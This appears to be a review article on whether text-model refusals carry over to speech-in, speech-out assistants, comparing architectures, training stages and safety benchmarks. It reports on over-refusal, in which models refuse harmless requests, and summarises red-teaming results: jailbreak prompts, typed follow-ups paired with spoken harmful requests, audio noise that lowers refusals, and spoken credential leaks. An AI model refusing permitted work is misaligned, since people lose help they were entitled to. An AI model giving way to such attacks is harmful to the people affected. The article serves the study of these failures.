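# Transferring Text-Model Safety Alignment to Speech-In, Speech-Out Models

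## How a text model becomes a voice assistant

A voice assistant takes spoken requests and gives spoken replies. Most current ones are built on a large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and writes its replies one token at a time. Before release, developers usually train the model further to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to make a poison. They do most of this safety training in text. If they then add components that let the model take in and produce sound, the model may not refuse a spoken request that it would refuse in writing, and its spoken reply may not match its written one.

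Some developers rely on the text model's refusals carrying over to speech. Others freeze the text model so that speech training cannot alter it, or pull the model's internal representations of speech and text closer together. Still others train the model to answer spoken requests as it already answers written ones, or train it on pairs of spoken replies in which one is better than the other. Each method acts on a specific part of the system at a specific stage of training.

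### The cascade and the integrated design

The older way to build a voice assistant is a cascade of three separate programs. Speech recognition software transcribes what the user said, a text model writes a reply to the transcript, and speech synthesis software reads the reply aloud. This helps safety because the text model receives the kind of input its developers used when they taught it to refuse. But Held, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* that a transcript drops tone and pace, and Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that transcription errors accumulate on the way to the text model. The lost information can matter for safety. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a child who asks how to replace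 a ceiling light bulb. The transcript is the same as an adult's, but step-by-step instructions are a bad answer only for the child.

The integrated design removes the intermediate transcript. A speech encoder turns sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). An adapter, which some papers call a projector or connector, converts those vectors into the same form as the token inputs of the text model, called the text backbone. A speech decoder then turns the backbone's text or internal states into audio. A model with all of these parts is a speech-in, speech-out model. Many published speech models lack the decoder and answer in writing, which is important when interpreting their safety results.

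The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model whose backbone has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 650 million in its speech encoder and 3 billion in its main speech decoder. The encoder takes the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds and condenses these measurements into one vector for each 80 milliseconds of audio. Any design needs some such condensing. Held and colleagues started from an encoder that produces a vector every 20 milliseconds, but people speak about one syllable every 150 milliseconds and a text token often covers several syllables, so their adapter had to combine many sound vectors into a few text-like ones. Other developers cut speech into discrete units and add these to the backbone's vocabulary, like words of another language. Aloufi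 and colleagues note that this loses fine acoustic detail, while continuous vectors keep more of it and so give sound more ways to influence the reply.

*WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source integrated systems still do not consistently beat strong cascades.

### The order of training

The Qwen Team built Qwen3-Omni from the weights of an existing text model, Qwen3, and kept them frozen while it trained the adapter and then the encoder. It then unfroze everything and trained on roughly 2 trillion tokens, of which 0.77 trillion were audio and 0.57 trillion text. A final pretraining stage used longer sequences. Post-training, which turns a predictor of tokens into an assistant, consisted of light fine-tuning on example conversations, then distillation (training the model to reproduce a stronger model's outputs), then reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies.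 The speech decoder went through four separate training stages. The same team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) follows the same pattern of freezing and then unfreezing, with about 2.5 trillion tokens in the unfrozen stage. The team reports that spoken queries remained harder for the model than written ones even after distillation, and it used reinforcement learning to make replies more consistent across the two.

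Developers differ in how much they change the text model. Held and colleagues took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and kept its weights frozen. They trained only the parts that feed speech into it, using about 3,500 hours of recordings. Their model answers in text only. For *GLM-4-Voice* (2024), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University continued pretraining a text model on up to 1 trillion tokens of speech and mixed speech and text, then fine-tuned it on spoken conversations.

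So developers may do safety training before or after speech training. If the backbone already refuses harmful requests, speech training has to preserve that behavior. When developers teach refusal afterwards, the result depends on whether their examples cover spoken requests as well as written ones.

### Three ways to produce a spoken reply

In the thinker–talker design, the backbone (the thinker) writes text and a smaller speech decoder (the talker) voices it. Qwen3-Omni's talker reads the backbone's text as plain tokens, along with audio and visual features from the conversation. One reason the Qwen Team gives for this choice is that a safety filter can change the text before the talker voices it.

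In an interleaved model, the backbone produces both text and speech, without a separate speaker. It writes a short run of text tokens, then a run of speech tokens that voice them, then more text. GLM-4-Voice, the example in *STITCH* (2025), alternates 13 text tokens with 26 speech tokens. At 12.5 speech tokens a second, each run of speech lasts about two seconds, and the developers chose the ratio so that the text always stays ahead of the speech. In both designs, the model speaks from text it has already written, so a refusal exists as text shortly before anyone hears it.

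Full-duplex models listen while they speak, so users can interrupt them, and the models can murmur "uh-huh" while the user is still talking. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey from November 2025, classifies most speech models of that time as turn-based, meaning they can't listen while they generate speech. The best-known full-duplex model is Moshi, which *RetroThinker* (2026) summarizes. Moshi processes three parallel streams: the user's audio, its own text and its own audio. At each 80-millisecond step, one network reads all three streams and predicts the next piece of text, and another network uses the result to predict eight audio tokens. The text still guides the voice, but the model no longer waits for the user to finish. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) also covers systems in which a separate controller, or a small predictor attached to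 the backbone, decides when to talk.

### Following one harmful question

Suppose a user asks aloud, "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?", and the backbone would refuse the same question if it were typed.

The speech encoder and adapter first convert the question into vectors for the backbone. These resemble the vectors of the typed question but are not identical to them, and Held and colleagues warn that minor differences can have a large effect on behaviour. The vectors may be close enough to the typed version for the backbone to answer on topic but too different to trigger a refusal. The encoder can also get a word wrong. If the model then replies harmlessly to a question nobody asked, this failure of comprehension can look like safety, which is why Aloufi and colleagues score only the requests that a model has understood.

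Next, the backbone either refuses or starts to answer. Several research groups look for this decision in a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) extends this search to spoken requests. The decision can go wrong even when the sound comes through well. Wang and colleagues tested models on requests whose words are innocent and whose risk lies only in the audio, such as a child's voice or slurred speech. The strongest models could usually identify the cue when asked about it directly, and they responded properly when it was written out, but they failed to act on it when it was only audible. When the words were harmful, as in the question about the email account, the models refused about as often in speech as in text. These results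 cover the content of the replies, not how a voice delivered them.

Even when the backbone writes a refusal such as "I can't help with that," the speech decoder still has to voice it, and spoken replies sometimes differ from their text. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a Mandarin benchmark, found repeated phrases, missing fragments and speech that stopped too early. *SLAM-Omni* (2024) reported that transcripts of speech from two models of that period, LLaMA-Omni and Mini-Omni2, differed from the models' own text by just over 10 percent of words. Those models are old by now, and the VocalBench-zh problems were worst in long replies, so a one-sentence refusal is probably fairly safe. A long reply that mixes warnings with information is at greater risk.

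The voice can also change what a reply conveys without changing its words. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) examines how models respond when a user in distress asks for closeness. The written reply often hedged or pointed to sources of help, and an audit of the transcript would have scored it as safe. But the model's voice became faster, lower and softer, and listeners noticed the shift.

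Full-duplex models add a timing problem. If the user pauses after "How do I get into an email account", a turn-based assistant waits for the rest, but a full-duplex one may already have started helping. *When Intent Arrives Late* (2026) tests this with pairs of requests, one harmless and one harmful, that start the same way and have a pause just before they differ. With the pause, three of the four full-duplex models tested were more likely to assist with the harmful requests. Full-duplex models did much better without such pauses. In *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025), where speakers took orderly turns, Moshi and the other models refused at least 90 percent of spoken harmful requests across ten rounds of conversation.

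### How text models learn to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning: developers show the model requests together with the replies they want and adjust its weights to make those replies more probable. For a request $x$ and a desired reply made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token after the request and the earlier tokens of the reply. Safety fine-tuning is the same procedure on harmful requests with safe replies, usually mixed with ordinary conversations. It takes surprisingly little. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5 percent of the training examples and the model then replied safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

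In preference training, people or another model judge which of two replies is better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first uses these comparisons to train a separate scoring model, then uses its scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three text models by supervised fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning and by a form of preference optimisation, and found that the method changed how the models compute a refusal internally. No method combined refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components with undiminished general ability and easy correction.

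Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to do such fine-tuning with relatively few computing resources. It leaves the model's original weight matrices unchanged and trains a pair of much smaller matrices for each chosen one. The model adds the product of each pair to the original weights. Papers often call these small matrices adapters too, but they are unrelated to the adapter between the speech encoder and the backbone.

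Safety training often causes over-refusal, in which a model refuses a request it could have answered safely (*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, 2026). In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill". In an extreme case, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune six text models on about 700 harmful prompts at a time, each paired with a refusal, and included no examples of helpful answers (*C-ΔΘ*, 2026). The models then refused 93 to 100 percent of harmful prompts and between 18.6 and 99.2 percent of harmless ones.

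Refusing a harmless request makes a model less helpful, since the person had a legitimate need and got nothing. It also makes safety scores a poor guide to quality, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. But this problem is avoidable. XSTest is a set of written prompts that checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. The open text model in *Olmo 3* (2025) scored 93.0 on it after supervised fine-tuning and 92.1 after DPO, and its two final versions scored 93.9 and 91.8.

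Speech makes it harder to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because background sound can make an alarming sentence innocent. Yang and colleagues built spoken test items of this kind, and the 12 audio models they tested refused between 17.8 and 66.2 percent of them. The items were designed to provoke refusals, so refusal rates in everyday use should be lower.

### Two rates, and two kinds of evidence

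The unsafe answer rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers usually call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The two rates have different denominators. On XSTest, for example, the unsafe answer rate is calculated over 200 unsafe prompts and the over-refusal rate over 250 safe ones (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026).

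Suppose someone records all 450 requests as speech and plays them to a model. It gives harmful answers to 30 of the 200 unsafe requests, an unsafe answer rate of 15 percent, and refuses 25 of the 250 safe ones, an over-refusal rate of 10 percent. After a round of safety fine-tuning, it gives only 6 harmful answers (3 percent) but refuses 75 safe requests (30 percent). A paper that reported only the unsafe answer rate would show a fivefold improvement and leave out the threefold rise in over-refusal.

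A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still respond harmlessly, for example with general remarks on the topic. Aloufi and colleagues gave Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio 1,400 harmful requests in synthetic speech and scored the text replies. Phi-4-Multimodal refused 50 percent of the requests it understood, answered 40 percent harmlessly, and gave unsafe answers to about 10 percent. The figures for Qwen2-Audio were 46, 42 and 11 percent. Counting every non-refusal as unsafe would have made the unsafe answer rate look about five times as high as it was for both models.

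That study provides input-side evidence, since the requests are spoken and the researchers score written replies. Output-side evidence comes from the spoken reply or a transcript of it. Most published safety tests of speech models provide only input-side evidence, even for models that can talk. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen3-Omni scored 99.3 out of 100 on spoken versions of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and lists the result under audio input and text output. Chen and colleagues also judged safety from their models' text and scored speech only for style.

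Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TELEVAL*, a benchmark of spoken conversation in Chinese, argue that text scores alone cannot describe a spoken response, because a model's speech and text may differ in content. They transcribe the spoken reply with speech recognition software and count the words or characters that differ from the written one. The check is easy to run, but transcription errors count against the model, and it doesn't measure tone. Without this check, how far input-side results can be trusted depends on the model's design. A talker that reads finished text should rarely turn a short refusal into an answer, but a full-duplex model may start speaking a helpful answer before its text stream reaches the refusal.

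## How far text refusals carry over without speech safety training

The simplest way to make a voice assistant refuse harmful requests is to rely on the safety training of its text backbone. A backbone that has learned to refuse a typed question should also refuse the spoken version if the two produce similar enough input vectors. The developer then needs no spoken examples of harmful requests and avoids the over-refusal that more safety fine-tuning can cause. In designs that generate speech from text the backbone has already written, the spoken reply should also be a refusal.

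### OpenAI's 2024 result

OpenAI made the clearest published claim that safety training transfers from text to speech when it launched a voice mode running on GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers the model's risks and tests, reports that the safety training done for text "successfully carried over to audio output".

OpenAI converted the prompts from its existing text safety tests to speech with speech synthesis and played them to GPT-4o. It then transcribed the spoken replies and scored the transcripts with its standard text classifier. GPT-4o scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio for avoiding unsafe answers, so the unsafe answer rate rose from about 5 to about 7 percent. For avoiding over-refusal, it scored 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio. The results are therefore evidence about the model's spoken output.

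OpenAI named several weaknesses in the method. A speech synthesis system can misread a prompt, so an apparent model failure may be a synthesis error. Synthetic speech may also differ from real users' audio, which has varied intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. And a transcript omits problems in the sound itself, such as sound effects or a voice the model should not use. OpenAI did run a set of safety conversations in 27 English voices from speakers in many countries, and found that the model's refusals did not vary with the voice.

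GPT-4o is a single network that OpenAI trained on text, images and audio together, and its post-training included audio. Its text and speech scores were close, and it is plausible that text training was the main reason. But the comparison has no version of the model without audio post-training, so it cannot separate the effect of text training from that of audio post-training.

Text refusals also carried over only for requests that OpenAI's text rules already forbade. A request to identify a stranger from a recording of their voice has no typed equivalent. Among requests of this kind that should have been refused, an early version of GPT-4o responded correctly to 83 percent, and the released version, after specific training, responded correctly to 98 percent. OpenAI also ran a moderation filter over transcripts of both sides of the conversation to block harmful content that the model let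 through.

### When the harm is in the words

The best support from outside OpenAI comes from VoxSafeBench. Its content tests include more than 8,700 harmful items in English and Chinese, covering 20 kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues gave the models each request as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. A text model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the content of the replies, so this is evidence about speech input rather than speech output. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or steered the user towards safe help without giving harmful detail.

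| Model | English, text | English, varied speech | Chinese, text | Chinese, varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | no text input | 97.3 | no text input | 94.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 91.0 |

*Percentage of harmful requests refused, without jailbreak prompting.*

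Every open model refused more than 91 percent of the requests in every condition, and none had its refusal rate fall by more than about two points from text to speech. Google's Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech than in text. Gemini-3-Flash had the clearest drop, just over four points in Chinese. GPT-4o-Audio has no text score for comparison, but its refusal rate in speech is consistent with what OpenAI reported two years earlier.

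*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 38 speech models and found no report of safety alignment (filtered data, safety training or guardrails) for the open models Kimi-Audio, Mimo-Audio or Qwen3-Omni. If that documentation is roughly complete, these models' refusals of spoken requests come mostly from their text backbones or the text data in their training.

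Besides these plain requests, Wang and colleagues used jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request or lead up to it over several turns. Refusal rates fell sharply in both text and speech, and for some models they fell further in text. Gemini-3-Flash refused 17 percent of English single-turn jailbreaks in text and 48 percent in speech. Only refusals that a model already has can carry over to speech, and their weaknesses carry over too.

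The pattern did not hold for credentials. Wang and colleagues asked the models to repeat, format, check or save invented secrets such as account numbers and passwords. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed 24 percent of them when the request came as text, 78 percent in clean speech and 81 percent in varied speech. The sharp loss appears only in Google's two models, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a general exception to carry-over. The open models had little protection to lose and leaked slightly less in speech than in text. Qwen3-Omni leaked 73 percent in text and about 70 percent in speech. Gemini-3-Pro protected credentials fairly well in text but lost most of that protection in speech, while its refusals of openly harmful requests held up or improved. A single rate therefore cannot describe how well one model's safety training carries over.

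### Studies that found worse behaviour in speech

The earliest systematic comparison, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), found much larger losses. The researchers converted 350 harmful questions, on topics such as fraud and malware, into synthetic speech and played them to five audio models. They also typed the questions to the same models and to the text backbones of the four open ones. Llama Guard 3, a text model trained to spot harmful content, scored the replies. The four open models answered spoken questions unsafely 69 percent of the time on average, while Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro did so less than 2 percent of the time.

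The 69 percent is the share of questions that drew at least one harmful reply in five attempts. On average, about 51 percent of individual replies were harmful. Also, two of the four models, SALMONN-7B and SALMONN-13B, were built on versions of Vicuna, a text model that had not been trained for safety. Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies to 40 percent of the plain typed questions, so there were few refusals to carry over.

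The remaining models, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, had a backbone that did refuse, giving harmful replies to plain typed questions 2.2 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful replies to the same typed questions 6.6 percent of the time, so part of the loss occurred before any speech was involved. When the question was spoken and nothing else was in the prompt, the rate was 10.1 percent.

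But the main experiment always paired the spoken question with a typed instruction to generate detailed steps. With that instruction, Qwen2-Audio's rate on spoken questions rose to 28.1 percent, compared with 10.9 percent when the researchers typed both parts. For Qwen-Audio, the figures were 56.7 and 19.5 percent. The instruction raised the rate far more alongside speech than alongside text. Users of a speech-in, speech-out model don't normally type such an instruction while they talk, so the 10.1 percent without it is closer to their situation.

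RedVox is a much newer test with real voices. Savoldi and colleagues had 52 researchers write and record harmful requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Half agreed to release their recordings, leaving 26 voices and 3,414 test items. About two thirds of the items are requests for help with things like crime, drugs or weapons, and the rest are stereotypes about social groups. In the spoken condition, the participant spoke the harmful part, such as "I want to buy an unregistered firearm", and typed a short follow-up, such as "Please tell me how". For comparison, the models got the whole request as text, either alone or with a recording of silence or noise.

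GPT-5.5 classified the replies as safe, controversial or unsafe, and separately marked those that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. The eight models gave controversial or unsafe replies to 10–44 percent of requests when the harmful part was spoken. Among the open models, this rate was generally higher for text with noise than for text alone, and highest for speech. Qwen3-Omni was a partial exception, since only one type of audio raised its rate.

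Adding a recording with no speech in it to the same typed request raised the share of controversial or unsafe replies from Mistral's open model Voxtral by up to 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues had found a similar effect in Qwen-Audio, where silence or random noise changed the per-question failure rate by up to 33 points. In these models, some of the loss of safety comes from the presence of audio itself, and better speech recognition would not remove that part.

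RedVox does not test fully spoken requests. Savoldi and colleagues left them out because earlier work had shown that models follow purely spoken instructions less well, and misunderstandings would have made the scores harder to interpret. That is a fair reason, but it means the two studies with the worst results for speech both relied mainly on mixed prompts, which paired harmful speech with typed text urging the model to answer. Neither tested the replies as audio.

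### Hard prompts and GPT-Live

OpenAI no longer relies on text safety training carrying over to voice. In July 2026 it made GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex model, the default voice model for paying users. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-Live-1 to respond safely using the same infrastructure as its flagship models, and the voice model can hand over complex work to those models. Separate monitors check both sides of the conversation in real time and can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

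Testers probed an early version that had received no safety training, to establish a baseline. The model already complied with OpenAI's policy in some areas, including voice cloning and impersonation. The testers' findings made sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm priorities for further work.

OpenAI also built new tests for voice. For one set, it generated difficult prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. Scores rose from 0.63 with the older voice mode to 0.97 with GPT-Live-1 on illicit behaviour, from 0.57 to 0.84 on mental health, and from 0.72 to 0.98 on self-harm.

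The differences were smaller on another set, which came from recordings that users had agreed to share. The older mode scored 0.74 on illicit behaviour against 0.97 for GPT-Live-1, and the two tied at 0.96 on personal data. GPT-Live-1 scored slightly lower on emotional reliance, 0.82 against 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI describes transcribing these recordings before generating the replies, so it is unclear whether the models received audio or transcripts. In the synthetic set they clearly received audio.

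The 0.63 score and the 0.93 from 2024 measure different things. The 2024 figure is an average over a broad set of existing safety tests. For the new tests, OpenAI deliberately looked for cases and topics that the older voice mode handled badly, and it warns that the resulting scores do not reflect rates in real use.

A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that 5 percent of the requests in a broad test are as hard as the synthetic illicit-behaviour prompts, and that a model answers 37 percent of those unsafely. If it answers 5.4 percent of the rest unsafely, its overall rate is

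$$0.05 \times 37 + 0.95 \times 5.4 \approx 7.0 \text{ percent},$$

which is the figure from 2024. The 5 percent is invented, but any small share of hard cases gives a similar result.

Prompt selection also exaggerates the new model's improvement. If a tester collects prompts on which one model failed, a second model of equal quality will usually do better on them, because it fails on somewhat different prompts. This applies most to the set of user recordings, which OpenAI built around the older mode's bad replies. OpenAI chose the synthetic prompts from weak areas rather than individual failures, so the effect should be smaller there, and selection can't explain all of the jump from 0.63 to 0.97.

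The GPT-Live tests have no typed versions of their prompts, so they are weak evidence about why the older voice mode fell short. Its refusals may not have carried over to speech, or the underlying model might have answered the same prompts in text as well. The tests are good evidence that a voice model can improve a lot with dedicated work.

### Why the tests disagree

Qwen2-Audio appears in several of these studies, so it shows how much the result depends on the test.

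| Study | Harmful requests | Scorer | Unsafe when typed (%) | Unsafe when spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 350 questions | Llama Guard 3 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | the same, plus a typed request for detailed steps | Llama Guard 3 | 10.9 | 28.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | 520 requests from AdvBench | GPT-4o | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Aloufi and colleagues | 1,400 requests in 14 categories | gpt-oss-safeguard | – | 11.4 |

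The third row comes from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. The figure in the last row covers only requests that the model understood. Aloufi and colleagues compare speech with text by the relative loss of safety performance, 31 percent for Qwen2-Audio and 22 percent for Phi-4-Multimodal. The same model looks slightly safer in speech in one study and clearly less safe in the others, and its unsafe answer rate on spoken requests ranges from 1.5 to 28 percent.

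**The choice of requests** accounts for some of this. AdvBench requests are blunt, and developers may well have trained their models on similar ones. Other collections include topics where a refusal is less obviously right. In Aloufi and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 85 percent of requests involving privacy violations but only 10 percent of those on controversial topics, so its average refusal rate depends heavily on the mix. RedVox has many stereotypes, such as the claim that Germans always work hard and arrive on time, and these drew the highest rates of controversial replies, but a model can agree with that claim and still refuse every request for a weapon.

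**The scoring method** can matter even more. Feng and colleagues scored the same replies by checking for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", counting any reply without them as a failure, and by having GPT-4o judge whether the reply was harmful. When the requests moved from text to speech, SALMONN-7B's failure rate rose by 67 points under phrase matching but by 4.5 points under GPT-4o's judgments. The model had mostly stopped using the stock phrases, and many of its new replies were harmless. Yang and colleagues also found that SALMONN produced a lot of irrelevant text.

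Refusal rates have the same problem. Wang and colleagues count a safe redirection as a refusal. Aloufi and colleagues don't, so their 46 percent for Qwen2-Audio isn't directly comparable to the 98 percent for Qwen3-Omni in VoxSafeBench. Misunderstandings can also distort the comparison. In RedVox, OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe replies, about 1 percent, but another 9.9 percent of its replies were harmless only because it had misheard or misread the request.

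Model generation matters too, though perhaps less than it seems. Feng and colleagues tested ten models on typed requests and on the same requests spoken in a neutral synthetic voice. The unsafe answer rate was higher in speech for five models and lower for the other five. The large increases were all in models that already gave many unsafe answers in text, namely SALMONN-7B (24 to 34 percent), SALMONN-13B (48 to 73 percent) and Typhoon-audio (45 to 64 percent). The other seven changed by less than three percentage points. The rate for Qwen2.5-Omni, the predecessor of Qwen3-Omni, fell from 1.0 to 0.2 percent.

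Refusals seem to carry over best where they were strong to begin with, but Qwen-Audio did very poorly in speech even though its backbone refused well. Newer models have problems too. In RedVox, about one in five replies across all types of input from Voxtral, a 2025 model, were unsafe. Phi-4-Multimodal did almost as badly, although its developer, Microsoft, documents safety training for it.

The speaker's voice has mattered less than OpenAI's caveats might suggest, at least for neutral speech. When Wang and colleagues replaced synthetic voices with recordings of three adults, average scores changed by at most 3.2 points. However, they ran this check on items where the risk was in the sound, not on plain harmful requests. In RedVox, most models treated native and non-native English speakers similarly.

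Some models give more unsafe answers when the speaker sounds angry. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3 percent of Feng and colleagues' requests in a neutral voice, 8 percent in an angry one, and 17 percent when the anger was strongest. For most of the other models, the rate barely changed. Wang and colleagues discarded every synthetic clip in which speech recognition software got more than 5 percent of the words wrong, which removed 9.2 percent of the clips in African-accented English and 6.8 percent of those in Indian-accented English. This makes the comparison with text cleaner, but it leaves out the unclear speech on which a model is most likely to go wrong.

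Results also vary by **language**. Across all the models and inputs in RedVox, 5.1 percent of replies to English requests were unsafe, compared with 10.0 percent for the other four languages. Voxtral's rate was 14 percent in English and 28 percent in Spanish and French. These figures combine typed and spoken requests, so they don't show that refusals carry over to speech less well in other languages. But English results probably overstate how safe a voice assistant is in other languages, and developers rarely check. Savoldi and colleagues found a safety evaluation in any language besides English for only 3 of the 38 models they surveyed.

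The same survey found little safety testing of spoken replies. The documentation for 11 of the 38 models described a safety evaluation and the languages it covered. Only one of those evaluations, for the English and Korean model Raon Speech, included spoken output. The rest scored only text, even for models that can produce speech.

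## Keeping the text model frozen

Qwen2-Audio did worse than its own text backbone even on typed questions, probably because speech training had changed how it handled text. A developer can prevent this by freezing the backbone and training only the parts that handle speech.

### What freezing guarantees

Treat the backbone as a function $f_\theta$ that takes a sequence of vectors and returns probabilities for the possible replies. For a typed request $x$, a fixed table $E$ turns each token into a vector. For a recording $a$, the speech encoder and adapter, with weights $\phi$, produce the vectors $A_\phi(a)$. The two kinds of request then lead to

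$$p_{\text{text}}(y \mid x) = f_\theta(E(x)), \qquad p_{\text{speech}}(y \mid a) = f_\theta(A_\phi(a)).$$

Speech training changes only $\phi$, which does not appear in the first expression, so the model handles every typed request exactly as it did before and keeps the same weaknesses to jailbreaks. Testing could not guarantee this, because a test covers only a sample of requests. Freezing also makes failures easier to trace. If a model refuses a typed request but answers the spoken version, the cause must be the vectors that reached the backbone, since nothing else differs.

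There is also a practical reason to freeze the backbone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Freeze-Omni* that matching the scale of its text training data would take around a million hours of recorded conversation, which few developers can collect. Training the backbone on much less speech tends to overwrite what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), which can include refusals.

The second expression has no such guarantee. Typed input consists only of entries from the table $E$, and the backbone learned to refuse using only those vectors. The adapter can output any vector, and it outputs a different number of vectors than the typed request has tokens. Freeze-Omni's adapter produces 12.5 vectors a second, so a harmful 12-word request that takes just under five seconds to say becomes about 60 vectors, several times as many as the typed version has. The backbone may well generalise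 from typed to spoken requests, but it was not trained to do so.

The guarantee for typed requests also holds only while the conversation contains no audio. Savoldi and colleagues found that adding a recording of silence or noise could change some models' replies to the same typed request, and frozen weights would not prevent that.

Finally, the guarantee does not extend to the spoken reply, because developers train the speech decoder separately.

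### Which parts each design trains

Wang, Li and colleagues built Freeze-Omni, which listens and speaks, on the text model Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They taught it to listen in three stages. First they trained the speech encoder as a speech recogniser. Then they connected it to the frozen backbone through an adapter, and trained the encoder and adapter until the backbone could transcribe speech. This pushes the adapter to produce vectors that a text model can read as words. In the last stage they froze the encoder and adapter too, and trained only a short sequence of vectors, placed before each question, that leads the backbone to answer the question instead of transcribing it. The backbone itself had written the training answers, for 60,000 conversations.

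The researchers also trained the speaking side in three stages. They started with a codec, which converts between sound and discrete speech tokens, then trained a speech decoder on about 3,000 hours of synthetic speech, and finally trained an extra module that lets the decoder read the backbone's internal states.

In *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) froze even more of the model. They trained only the adapter between the speech encoder, taken from OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, and the backbone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adapter has 131 million of the model's 8.8 billion parameters. Each of the 5 million training examples pairs a recording with the backbone's reply to a written description of it that includes labels such as the speaker's emotion and pitch. The model answers only in text.

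In *LLaMA-Omni*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2024) started from the same Llama model but trained it. In the first stage, they froze the speech encoder and trained the adapter and the backbone together on 200,000 spoken instructions. In the second, they trained only the speech decoder. A larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote the target replies under instructions to be brief and to avoid lists and brackets.

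| Design | Speech encoder | Adapter | Text backbone | Speech decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | trained, then frozen | trained, then frozen | frozen | trained |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | frozen | trained | frozen | none |
| LLaMA-Omni | frozen | trained | trained | trained |

The speech decoder can introduce errors whether or not the backbone is frozen. Wang, Li and colleagues transcribed 1,000 of Freeze-Omni's spoken replies and compared the transcripts with the written replies. The first version of the decoder got roughly 5 percent of the characters wrong, and the best version under 2 percent. Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate LLaMA-Omni's replies on a scale of 1 to 5. The written replies scored 3.99 and transcripts of the spoken ones 3.47. For two systems that passed their text to commercial speech synthesis software, the difference was less than 0.1. Neither comparison used harmful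 requests.

### How a frozen model can still fail

The same weights can perform worse when a question arrives as speech. Wang, Li and colleagues tested Freeze-Omni on spoken general-knowledge questions and its backbone on the typed versions, and scored the text replies. On one set the two were almost equal, at 44.7 and 45.1 percent correct. On trivia questions Freeze-Omni scored 53.9 percent and its backbone 63.9. Moshi lost much more, scoring 22.8 percent on trivia against 56.4 for its text backbone. Still, it's hard to agree with the researchers that Freeze-Omni is equally intelligent in speech and text. Mishearing probably explains much of the gap, since Freeze-Omni's encoder got between 4 and 10 percent of words wrong on standard English speech recognition tests, and trivia questions contain many names, which are easy to mishear.

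Lu and colleagues trained the adapter for a frozen Llama model several times on the same recordings and prompts, changing only which model had written the target replies. With Llama's own replies, training went well. With replies from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the system began to produce repetitive or nonsensical text after the fourth pass through the data. Llama's weights had not changed, but the adapter, trained to make Llama imitate another model, had learned to send it vectors that caused this failure. Replies from Google's Gemma 3 were even less predictable to Llama than Qwen2.5's, yet they made the system worse without causing the same breakdown, so a difference in writing style is not the whole explanation.

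If an adapter can make a frozen model produce nonsense, it could presumably also make the model answer requests it would refuse in text, especially if all the training replies were helpful. Lu and colleagues did not set out to test this.

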